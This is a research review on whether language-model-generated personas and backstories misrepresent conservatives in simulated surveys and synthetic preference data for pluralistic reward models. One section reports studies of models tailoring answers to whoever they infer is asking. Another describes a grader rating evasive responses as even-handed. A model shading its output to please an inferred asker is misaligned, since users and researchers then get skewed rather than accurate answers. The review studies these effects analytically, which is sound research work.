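The researchers drew 1,000 census profiles for each state and had a model vote as each person. With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and voter, the census profiles came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. The simulated electorate moved left as the amount of generated content increased, and with narratives, Kamala Harris won every state, including Wyoming, which Donald Trump actually won by more than 45 points.

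Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted left in the same way, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. The voting prompt already included an instruction to avoid "overly politically correct views", and other wordings that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference. The researchers also had each model vote using profiles written by the others, and concluded that the bias was not specific to one model. Yi-34B Chat was an exception as a voter, leaning strongly right in the 2020 election even with plain census profiles.

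The drift also appeared on questions unrelated to elections. As the profiles grew more detailed, the simulated people increasingly preferred a cleaner $35,000 car to a $25,000 one, a liberal arts degree to a technical one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare with these, but they also ran 500 questions from OpinionQA, which includes human answers. The level of detail also affected how closely the simulated answers matched real opinion on those questions, by an amount that varied with the topic.

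The profiles became more cheerful. Software that scores the tone of a text rated the narratives as the most positive of the generated profiles. Narratives about Floridians often contained words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" but lacked words about hardship.

The backstories seem to be sanitized by omission. Real voters lose jobs, fall into debt, get sick and suffer crime, and these experiences can shape their views on trade, welfare or policing. A profile that leaves them out gives the model little reason to produce an angry answer. The omission occurs before anyone asks a political question, so a test that counts refusals or checks answers against the profile would miss it.

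Leaving hardship out of the backstories could remove both the laid-off steelworker who wants tariffs and the evicted tenant who wants rent control, so the omission does not by itself favour one party. Li and colleagues suggest that the backstories' positive, emotional tone skews the answers, but they did not test whether adding hardship back would change the votes.

The generator chooses each person's party in the subjective profiles, so it could also create too many Democrats. Conservatives would then be underrepresented in the data, even if the remaining ones were portrayed accurately. This is a serious fault, but a different one from softening conservatives' opinions. The published analysis covers the profiles' tone and vocabulary, not how many received each party label.

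The extra text may also distract the voting model. A census profile contains only four facts, one of which is the state. A model can guess a Republican vote from "Wyoming" alone, but in a long narrative it may give the state less weight and rely more on its default lean. Padding the census profiles with neutral text of the same length would test this. Li and colleagues also had no base model for comparison, so they cannot attribute the drift to safety tuning.

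### What an explicit label changes

If safety training had made models unable or unwilling to express right-wing views, telling them to do so should have little effect. Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues tested this in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024), using 200,000 model-written persona descriptions from PersonaHub. Four small models responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test while playing each persona. The test places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10.

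Most profiles landed in the left-libertarian quarter. The researchers then added the label "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" to every profile. The table shows how far the average position moved, with positive numbers meaning a move to the right or toward authoritarianism.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
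|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.18 | +2.26 | −2.18 | −1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19 | +3.20 | +0.16 | +0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.29 | +2.44 | −0.15 | +0.47 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.60 | +1.13 | −1.99 | −1.27 |

The right-authoritarian label moved all four models substantially in the requested direction, which is evidence against a simple suppression account, in which the models cannot play such characters. The result fits better with the idea that the models default to left-libertarian politics unless the persona states otherwise. If so, they are more likely to misrepresent a conservative whose profile never mentions politics than one whose profile does.

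Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that the models moved less toward the left-libertarian position, perhaps because they were already close to it. Llama and Qwen did move less in that direction, and even became slightly more authoritarian under the left-libertarian label. But if we combine the two axes, Mistral and Zephyr moved further under the left-libertarian label than under the right-authoritarian one, so the four models have no common asymmetry.

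A large shift also doesn't show that a profile is accurate. The study had no human answers for comparison, so a profile could move three points and still be much milder than a real right-wing authoritarian. The study's multiple-choice format would also miss any softening in free text.

The test itself adds uncertainty. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the test's scoring formula and found that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one. Such a model would look authoritarian whatever the statements were. Random answers average out at the centre, so they can make a model look moderate. Bernardelle and colleagues used the test's original statements and did not report reversing the order of the options, so some of the movement on the social axis may come from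 the format.

### Longer descriptions of political beliefs

Debevc and colleagues controlled for these problems by varying the order of the options, the wording and the language. They tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 300 combinations of settings for each persona. Some personas were short ideological labels, and others described the person's economic and social principles in several sentences.

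In the larger models, the longer descriptions generally moved answers further from the model's default, especially toward the economic extremes. In models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, length made no difference. The added text here consisted of political principles, whereas Li and colleagues' generators could add hobbies and family pride. A longer profile can therefore strengthen or dilute a political identity, depending on what is added. Without human answers for comparison, a more extreme position could be either more accurate or exaggerated.

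The larger models could play both economic extremes. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire capitalism and −7.42 as a Marxist. The persona that failed was the authoritarian leftist. When seven of the models played it, 74% of their economic answers leaned left as requested, but only 48% of their social answers leaned authoritarian, about what chance would produce. When the same models played a right-wing authoritarian, an average of 67% of their social answers leaned authoritarian.

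Refusal phrases appeared in only 0.04% of the explanations the models gave for this persona's social answers, so refusals don't explain this failure. In one case, Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" and recommended rehabilitation, citing the social causes of crime. The model may have replaced a harsh left-wing character with a gentle one. The questionnaire may also contribute, since its authoritarian items include a claim of racial superiority that many real authoritarian leftists would reject.

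### When base models write the life story

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, used base models rather than chat models to write the backstories. They gave each model ten questions from an oral-history project, on topics such as childhood, neighbourhood, politics, race and mental health. Each prompt included the model's earlier answers, so the answers formed a life story averaging about 2,100 words. A chat model then rejected answers that contradicted the story or contained stray material such as computer code, but it did not filter answers by the opinions they expressed. The team collected about 41,000 stories and matched them to real survey participants by party and demographics.

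Five base models then answered three political surveys in character. The first asked partisans to rate each party's members on traits such as honesty. The second asked about undermining democracy, for example by ignoring rulings from the other party's judges. The third asked how partisans believe their opponents see them. The table averages the published Wasserstein distances from real respondents' answers over the five models, so lower numbers are better. The short backstories come from Anthology, an earlier method that only asks a model to tell its life story in a single answer.

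| Survey | Party | List of demographic facts | Short backstory | Long interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of each party | Democrats | 0.194 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| | Republicans | 0.237 | 0.133 | 0.137 |
| Undermining democracy | Democrats | 0.142 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| | Republicans | 0.174 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| How opponents see them | Democrats | 0.175 | 0.112 | 0.093 |
| | Republicans | 0.242 | 0.164 | 0.140 |

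Long interviews were much more accurate than lists of facts for both parties, which supports the prediction that detail helps. But moving from short backstories to long interviews helped Democrats more. Averaged over the three surveys, it cut the error by 25% for Democrats and 6% for Republicans, so accuracy improved for both parties but the gap in error between them grew from 0.02 to 0.04. Because the error is measured as a distance, it doesn't show whether the simulated Republicans were too mild or too extreme.

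The two methods differed in more than length, because the long interviews also came from a larger collection and passed the consistency check. Kang and colleagues therefore varied these factors separately with one model, Mistral-Small, on the survey about how opponents see each other. Increasing the number of interview questions from one to ten improved the fit for both parties. The consistency check cut the error more for Republicans (54%) than for Democrats (41%).

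For comparison, the team gave GPT-4o summaries of the backstories and had it reason step by step before answering. Its average error was 0.175 for Democrats and 0.165 for Republicans. GPT-4o was less accurate overall than the base models, but it was slightly more accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. The base models, which had no safety tuning, were less accurate for Republicans. This weakens the case that safety tuning causes the Republican disadvantage, although GPT-4o's different procedure limits the comparison.

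Kang and colleagues also asked chat models to write the stories, which tended to be about young professionals in or near the technology industry, whatever kind of person the team requested. Their published example is a Democrat who grew up in Seattle with two teachers for parents, writes software, runs half-marathons and mentors beginners. A Republican story from a base model is rambling and sometimes incoherent, but its narrator describes anxiety, a strict religious family and a gay friend who knows the narrator is "not a supporter". These are single examples, and the team did not measure how often each kind of model leaves out hardship or conservative views.

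Base models also produce a skewed sample. About 32% of their stories describe people under 30, who make up 18% of American adults. The team corrected for this by matching the stories to survey participants, but a developer who used the raw collection would not have that correction.

### When the details come from real people

A chat model can also write a backstory from facts about a real person rather than invented ones. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemma 3 27B the posts of about 3,000 Bluesky users and had it write a life story for each. It also had the same model write stories without posts, using the Anthology method. On a survey about artificial intelligence and human enhancement, the distance from real opinion fell from 0.49 without posts to 0.34 with them. On a survey about food and medicine, the posts made almost no difference (0.34 without, 0.36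 with).

The same model wrote up the facts in both conditions, so the improvement on the first survey suggests that the source of the facts matters as well as the model. But the remaining errors were large compared with the distance among real people, which was below 0.1 on both surveys. Neither survey was about politics, and the researchers did not compare liberal users with conservative ones. They also warn that the early users of one platform may not represent the wider public.

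The model invented claims even when it had many of a user's posts to draw on. Rahimzadeh and colleagues split a sample of the stories into separate claims and checked each one against the user's posts. The posts supported 58% of the claims for users with fewer than 20 posts and 75% for users with more than 200. More posts would therefore leave a skewed generator less room to add its skew, but would not remove that room entirely.

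Real facts can also mislead if the persona gives them too much weight. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, the researchers built the personas that exaggerated partisan feeling by filling fixed templates with answers from a 2020 American election survey. A participant's rating of 10 or below out of 100 for a group became "You hate" that group, and a rating of 90 or above became "You love" it. Agents with these full personas attributed every negative trait on a list to the opposing party.

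The researchers suggest that one reason for the exaggeration is that surveys record opinions on questions a person rarely thinks about, and a persona keeps all of those opinions in front of the model all the time. They tried to counteract this by adding a love or hatred of soccer to the personas, but political polarization did not change. Removing a few partisan lines had reduced it, so the choice of details mattered more than their number.

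Republican agents were more reluctant than Democratic agents to follow opponents only after the researchers removed partisan lines from the personas. With all of those lines removed, 46% of Democratic agents and 22% of Republican agents said they would follow someone from the other party. In a study of real Twitter users during the 2012 election, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. By that standard, the shorter personas portrayed Democrats less accurately than Republicans, making them too tolerant. The standard is imperfect because the Twitter study covered politically engaged users and measured whom they followed, not whom they said they would follow.

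A backstory can be worded to produce a desired result. To offset a progressive lean among simulated moderate voters, *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) rewrote their profiles to say that they had supported both camps and were about equally likely to choose either. The moderates then split roughly 50–50. This shows that the model followed the description, but not that real Korean moderates would have voted that way.

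### Length or authorship

Who writes a backstory matters more than its length, because the effect of length reverses depending on the writer. Extra material made simulated voters less like real ones when chat models invented it and more like them when base models wrote it. When the same chat model did the writing, adding a real person's posts improved the fit on one survey and made little difference on another. No study varied both length and authorship while keeping the voters, questions and answering model the same, so the size of the authorship effect is unknown. The base-model interviews were, on average, the most accurate personas in their study, but they still fit Democrats better than Republicans.

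## Is safety tuning the cause?

Safety tuning may contribute to the errors, but no study has isolated its effect. In the closest comparison, post-training reduced the accuracy of simulated conservatives more than that of simulated liberals. However, post-training includes much besides safety tuning, and pretraining text already leans left.

### Four explanations

Suppose a generator portrays a man who wants immigration almost stopped as wanting it slightly reduced, but portrays an equally committed supporter of open borders accurately. Four causes could produce this result.

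Safety tuning may penalise restrictionist opinions themselves. The people or models that rate answers during training might mark these opinions as harmful even when they are politely worded, and the generator would then learn to avoid them. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that some lean of this kind is unavoidable.

A content rule applied equally to both sides could have the same effect. Suppose 30 of every 100 statements by real restrictionists insult somebody, compared with 10 of every 100 by supporters of open borders. A generator that drops half of all insulting statements would drop 15 of every 100 restrictionist statements and 5 of every 100 statements supporting open borders.

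The lean may also come from pretraining. A base model trained on more left-leaning text may have learned the restrictionist's case mainly from his opponents' descriptions of it. Finally, the generator may be tailoring its output to whoever it infers is asking, for example by softening the character for a developer it infers is a progressive researcher.

The explanations make different predictions:

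| Explanation | Asymmetry in the base model | Asymmetry when both sides' statements are equally harsh | Effect of changing the stated asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a viewpoint | Little or none | Remains | Little |
| Even-handed content rule | Little or none | Disappears | Little |
| Pretraining text | Already present | Remains | Little |
| Accommodation | Probably weaker | Remains | Large |

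Several of these causes can operate at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

### Base models against post-trained models

The comparison of base and tuned models goes back to OpinionQA in 2023. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, scoring how closely each model's answers matched those of various groups of Americans, with 1 being a perfect match. Without a persona, OpenAI's base model davinci matched very conservative and very liberal people about equally well (0.772 and 0.768). For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711. The score for very conservative people was therefore lower by about twice as much as the score for very liberal people.

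AI21's feedback-tuned model behaved much like the base models, so the shift may depend on how a developer collects and uses feedback. OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, well-educated and well-paid groups, which partly resemble the young, college-educated workforce OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. Raters' tastes could therefore have shifted the models without any safety rule. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI's production data and workforce are not public. They also had to rely on incomplete descriptions to decide which models were base models.

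Most of the models, all of which are now obsolete, matched a group better on 500 contentious questions when told to answer as a member of it, but none of the gaps between groups disappeared.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison, using three matched pairs of base and post-trained models: Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and two sizes of OLMo 3, a family whose developers publish its training data. Each model answered 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey in free text, 100 times each, as a member of one of six groups or as an unspecified American. Another language model then assigned each answer to one of the survey's four options.

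The table shows the Wasserstein distance from real people's answers before and after post-training. The last column gives the distance for a simulation that uses all four options equally often.

| Simulated group | Qwen3-14B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B | Equal use of all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.43 → 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Republicans | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 0.48 → 0.64 | 0.50 |
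| Very liberal | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Very conservative | 0.50 → 1.02 | 0.45 → 0.66 | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.50 |

Post-training made every simulation less accurate. The gap in error between Republicans and Democrats widened in two of the three pairs, and its average rose from 0.04 to 0.10. The average gap between very conservative and very liberal people rose from about zero to 0.18, although Qwen3-14B accounts for most of that increase. After post-training, all three models still simulated Democrats more accurately than a baseline that uses every answer option equally often, but they simulated Republicans less accurately than that baseline.

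A loss of variety in the models' answers could produce much of this result, which looks like strong evidence that post-training disfavours conservatives. The real Republicans' answers were closer to an even spread across the four options, so a model that gives nearly the same answer every time will make a larger error for Republicans even if it isn't biased against their views. The post-trained models did repeat themselves, with 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs between answers as the base models.

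Differences between groups also grew after post-training, which conflicts with the idea that tuning simply mutes every group's views. They were about 0.7 times as large as in the survey in the base models, and about twice as large as in the survey after post-training. Repetition may explain part of this increase too. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a tax, the real difference is 20 points, but a model that always gives each group's majority answer produces a difference of 100 points. The doubling is measured across all six groups, including Protestants and people with high incomes, so it does not establish how much the difference between the two parties grew.

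Some of the difference between the base and post-trained models may also come from the prompt. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had stated their group, while the post-trained models were instructed to simulate someone.

The models retained information about Republicans after post-training. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the post-trained OLMo 32B to estimate the percentage of Republicans choosing each option, its error was 0.33, about half its error when playing Republicans. Its estimates were slightly more accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team tested only on estimation, was less accurate for Republicans, with an error of 0.31 compared with 0.22 for Democrats.

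Post-training also makes models worse at predicting people's responses on subjects unrelated to politics. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In one task, participants decide whether a string of letters is an English word. Base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison.

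The average effect sizes were small, at 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in reasoning and 0.07 for training to process images. Training a model to read images has no obvious connection with harmful opinions, so a less accurate simulation after post-training is not by itself evidence that safety tuning is the cause. The loss of accuracy has grown in newer models, from 0.02 for instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The experiments are not about politics, so they cannot show whether simulations of one political side lose more accuracy.

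### Partisan knowledge that no longer reaches the output

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a probe that gives Republican-sounding text a high score and Democratic-sounding text a low one. Both versions of the model then continued 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the tuned model's from −0.01 to 0.39.

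Tuning also changed the text. After the words "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the tuned model introduced the organisation and listed its positions. The same thing happened with the American Civil Liberties Union, a group more associated with the left. The tuned model described both groups instead of speaking as them, which counts against a one-sided penalty in this model.

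Tam then separated the model's activity into thousands of features and picked out five with recognisable political content, including attacks on Joe Biden and progressive advocacy. These features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the tuned one. Tam also artificially strengthened two of them. With the anti-Biden feature strengthened, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", and with the progressive feature strengthened, it called them a moral imperative. The tuned model gave a balanced description in both cases.

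Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output. The disconnection is not permanent, because in earlier work Tam made the tuned model write partisan text by amplifying the whole partisan direction instead of a single feature. A persona may have a similar effect with words alone, since Kozlowski and colleagues found that one line made the same model adopt conservative moral views.

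Tam's own prompts contained no personas, so they do not test whether a character would be muted. The probe also came from the tuned model, so the base model's scores are not a reliable measure of left and right. The study covers a single small model from 2024.

### A lean in the training text

Direct evidence from training data supports the pretraining explanation. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the text used to train three open model families. They found between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the pretraining data. Their classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

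The later training data was more lopsided, though a smaller share of it was political. OLMo 3's example answers contained 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and its preference pairs contained 4.5. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions across eight policy areas, and post-training changed only the strength of its positions. This suggests that post-training amplified a lean created in pretraining.

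Across the eight areas, the positions in a model's training data correlated strongly with the model's own positions (0.88 on average). But all the datasets leaned the same way, so the correlation cannot show which of them shaped a model, and Ceron and colleagues do not claim causation. Other work suggests that pretraining matters less. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that base models are often fairly neutral and that instruction-tuned models are further left. But base models follow survey prompts poorly, and their inconsistent answers can make them look neutral.

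These studies measure models' default political lean, but *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) includes an experiment on simulated political candidates. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write either progressive or conservative arguments as training examples. Progressive arguments made simulations of right-wing candidates much less accurate. Conservative arguments also reduced accuracy for left-wing candidates, but by less. Neither kind consistently improved simulations of the side it favoured.

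A slant in example answers can therefore worsen a model's simulations of one political side, even without refusals or rules about harm. If OLMo's example answers have a similar effect, an asymmetry could appear during post-training but have little to do with safety tuning.

### The person the model thinks is asking

The evidence on accommodation comes from Törnberg and Schimmel, who tested six models in April 2026 on 500 strongly partisan survey questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved 0.081 toward Republican opinion, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. They moved only 0.010 the other way, about an eighth as far, when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

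A simpler count makes the difference look smaller. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share rose to between 85% and 93% for the progressive asker and fell to between 14% and 43% for the conservative asker. The models started well to the left, so they had more room to move right.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that the most left-leaning models moved most when the asker was conservative, with a correlation of 0.80 between starting position and movement. They argue that these models should have moved least if training had made models resist conservative cues.

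This argument is weaker than the correlation suggests. The correlation is based on only six models, and the distance each model moved is calculated partly from its starting position. If all six had ended at the same point, the ones that started furthest left would automatically have moved furthest. The final positions are better evidence, because they show that tuning had not removed these models' ability to select conservative answers. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether the models would argue for those answers as strongly as they could.

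The prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could also treat as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed to their result. If so, the result is closer to role-play than they intended, and is stronger evidence that models can adopt conservative positions on request.

Accommodation could still distort synthetic data. When the researchers had the models describe who was likely asking an ordinary survey question, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test, the models guessed 75% of the time that the asker wanted the answer Democrats prefer. A request from a data pipeline also looks like research, so a generator might write every character to suit an academic reader. This is plausible because Fu and colleagues found that a user's identity still affects a model's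 answers during role-play. A developer could test the idea by keeping the persona the same and changing only the description of the requester.

### Harsh characters and neutral rules

Some models portray unpleasant characters poorly, whatever the characters' politics. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had then-current models play 800 fictional characters, 200 from each of four moral levels. Language models scored the portrayals, deducting points for out-of-character behaviour. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

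The largest drop came between flawed good people and egoists, neither of whom intended to do harm. Among the villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness brought the heaviest deductions. In one scene, two calculating rulers were supposed to manipulate each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 did not sustain the scheming and had them shout insults and threats.

A generator with this habit would sanitize characters based on their moral tone, not their party. It might turn a nationalist who despises migrants into a worried neighbour, and a revolutionary who lies for the cause into an earnest campaigner. This fits the earlier case in which Gemma 3 27B, playing an authoritarian leftist, recommended rehabilitation for criminals.

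Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they tested no base models, so weak examples of villains in ordinary training text could also explain it. The language models that judged the performances may miss the same flaws as the models that played the characters. Some details do not fit the pattern. For example, the average deduction was larger for loyal heroes (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33).

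If moral tone determines what a generator softens, the political result depends on how often each side's real statements sound harsh. Research on social media shows how a neutral rule can have unequal results. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 American election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had shared a pro-Biden one (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

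The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The difference remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, so biased fact-checkers cannot explain it. A uniform rule against misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions among Trump supporters. The analysis does not rule out that Twitter was also biased.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar imbalance on X, where a diverse group of users has to agree that a post is misleading. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. A rule against hostility could affect liberals more. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed retweets of messages from members of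 Congress and found that the messages liberals shared scored higher on a standard measure of toxicity. Which side a neutral rule affects more may therefore depend on whether it targets falsehood or hostility.

The comparison with social media shows that unequal outcomes do not prove an unequal rule, but it does not show that any generator applies its rule equally. Researchers could examine what Twitter users had posted before they were suspended. A generator leaves no record of the statements it avoided writing, so a similar test would need real statements from both sides, matched for harshness or accuracy. Misinformation is also an imperfect parallel because many political opinions are neither true nor false.

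Even if the safety rule were even-handed, the data would still be inaccurate, and losing more content from one political side than the other would still count as asymmetric sanitization. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because trying to correct a political bias in the rule would not help if the rule had none.

### Developers' own tests

The tests of political even-handedness that AI companies publish concern how an assistant treats its users. Anthropic has reported political-bias assessments for its models since February 2025 and later automated them. It uses pairs of prompts that approach one topic from opposing perspectives, such as requests to defend and to attack the same law. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the prompts represent common ways people ask Claude for help.

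OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) covers ChatGPT's text responses. According to The Decoder, the evaluation used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative. Strongly liberal prompts drew more biased responses than strongly conservative ones, though the difference was smaller for GPT-5 than for earlier models.

Both approaches would have to change before they could assess simulated users. AI News' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* lists amplifying a user's political views among the faults OpenAI counts, but a generator playing an angry partisan has to express strong views. If a developer trained a model to avoid this fault in every setting, partisan characters on both sides could become milder.

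A grader can also miss an omission. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but did not do what the prompt asked. A grader could similarly pass a character who is pleasant but avoids the subject.

Neither company's test scores simulated users separately or compares a character's opinions with those of real people. A generator could therefore do very well on either test and still soften one side's characters. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias.

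### Finding the stage responsible

To narrow down which stage of post-training added an asymmetry, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages, as well as the base model and the finished chat model. Suppose the asymmetry is 0.1 in the base model, 0.3 after training on example answers, 0.3 after training on preference pairs and 0.4 after reinforcement learning. Training on example answers would then account for most of the increase. The checkpoints have to come from one training pipeline, because models from different pipelines also differ in pretraining data and size.

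*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates the method on a question close to user simulation. In each test, a user writes that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one, and the message stops just before the result. The model then predicts the user's next word. A neutral predictor should give each result a 50% chance.

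Most base models gave the harmless result a chance close to 50%. Among the post-trained models, Qwen2.5 14B gave it an average chance of 83% and Llama 3.1 8B gave it 54%. The models had learned to favor harmless tasks as assistants, and this affected their predictions of what a user would say. An assistant's caution could carry over to simulated users in the same way, but the test used harmful tasks such as fraud and included no political opinions.

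In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference was absent from the checkpoint trained on example answers and appeared after training on preference pairs. A parallel version built for reasoning went through the same kinds of stages and never developed the preference. Its preference pairs compared good and bad reasoning, while the chat version's compared responses to users. The content of the training data therefore matters more than the type of training stage.

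Other properties may appear earlier in training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that training a smaller OLMo 3 model on example answers roughly doubled its total measured bias, and that later stages added more. A political asymmetry could also emerge either earlier or later in training.

Comparing checkpoints can only narrow the cause to one training stage, which may mix safety examples with ordinary ones. To isolate safety tuning, researchers would have to train two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the safety examples and one with harmless replacements, then give both copies the same left-wing and right-wing personas. They could start with OLMo 3's published data and checkpoints. Grief-Albert and colleagues used models from this family to simulate Democrats and Republicans, but compared only the base and final versions.

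## How would a skew in the data change a pluralistic reward model?

A skew would make the reward model less accurate about users whose views the generator sanitizes, and keeping separate scores for each group might not prevent this. Softened choices do more damage than the same number of refusals, and tests that use data from the same generator can miss the damage entirely. Experiments on pluralistic reward models have mostly used non-political preferences, so the political rates in the worked examples are invented to show the mechanism.

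### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that somebody prefers one to the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between them. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

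Training runs the formula in reverse, because the data contains choices rather than scores. If a group chooses A with frequency p, the gap that best fits its choices is:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A pluralistic reward model does this separately for each user or group.

### What softened choices do

Suppose many pairs in a dataset contain a right-coded answer, which real conservatives choose 80% of the time, and a left-coded answer, which real liberals choose 80% of the time. When the generator plays a conservative, it flips a quarter of the right-coded choices to the milder, left-coded answer. When it plays a liberal, it flips only 5% of the left-coded choices to the right-coded answer.

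| Illustrative figures | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Real people who choose their own side's answer | 80% | 80% |
| Real score gap | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Own-side choices that the generator flips | 25% | 5% |
| Own-side choices left in the data | 60% | 76% |
| Score gap the reward model learns | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| Share of the gap lost | 71% | 17% |

Flipping a quarter of the choices removes 71% of the gap because each flip takes away a right-coded choice and adds a left-coded one. The odds fall from 4:1 to 1.5:1.

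A single reward model for everyone would make a different mistake. If the two groups are the same size, real people are evenly split between the answers. In the synthetic data, 60% of conservatives and 24% of liberals choose the right-coded answer, an average of 42%, so the model would learn that people prefer the left-coded answer by 58% to 42%. A model with separate group scores avoids this mistake because it still learns that conservatives prefer the right-coded answer, but it greatly underestimates by how much.

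For people with milder preferences, flips can reverse the preference the model learns. If a group of conservatives chooses the right-coded answer 60% of the time and the generator flips a quarter of those choices, the rate falls to 45%, and even a model with a separate score for this group will learn that its members prefer the left-coded answer.

Ordinary labelling noise behaves differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates noisy labellers by dividing every score gap by the same number. Doubling that number halves every gap, so a labeller who was right about a pair 90% of the time would be right 75% of the time. This weakens all preferences but reverses none, and if it affects both political groups equally, an even split stays even. A developer who treats softening as random noise will expect more data to average it out, but more data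 from the same generator would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap.

### What a smaller gap does to the assistant

A gap of 0.41 still favours the right-coded answer, but conservatives may not get the answers they want, because other qualities also affect the score and can easily outweigh such a small gap. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 former PRISM participants compare four models. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant chose it, which equals 0.45 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. By that estimate, a left-coded answer would have to be about 300 characters longer to overcome the real conservative gap, but only about 90 longer to overcome the softened one.

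The effect also depends on the assistant's original behaviour, because developers usually penalise an assistant for moving away from it during reinforcement learning. Under the standard penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the original odds of an answer by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1 and the assistant originally gives the right-coded answer 20% of the time. For conservative users, training would raise that share to 50% with the real gap but only 27% with the softened one. For liberal users, it would raise the left-coded share from 80% to 94% with the real gap and 93% with the softened one. An assistant that starts with a left-leaning default would therefore fall short for conservative users by much more than for liberal ones.

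### Why refusals can do less harm

In the POLI-SHIFT test of users who described themselves, Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives 13.5% of the time and liberals 3.1%. If a generator refused simulated users at those rates but flipped none of their choices, 865 of every 1,000 comparisons would remain for conservatives and 969 of every 1,000 for liberals. If the refusals were random within each group, 80% of the remaining conservative choices and 20% of the remaining liberal ones would still be right-coded. The right-coded share of the combined data would fall only from 50% to 48.3%.

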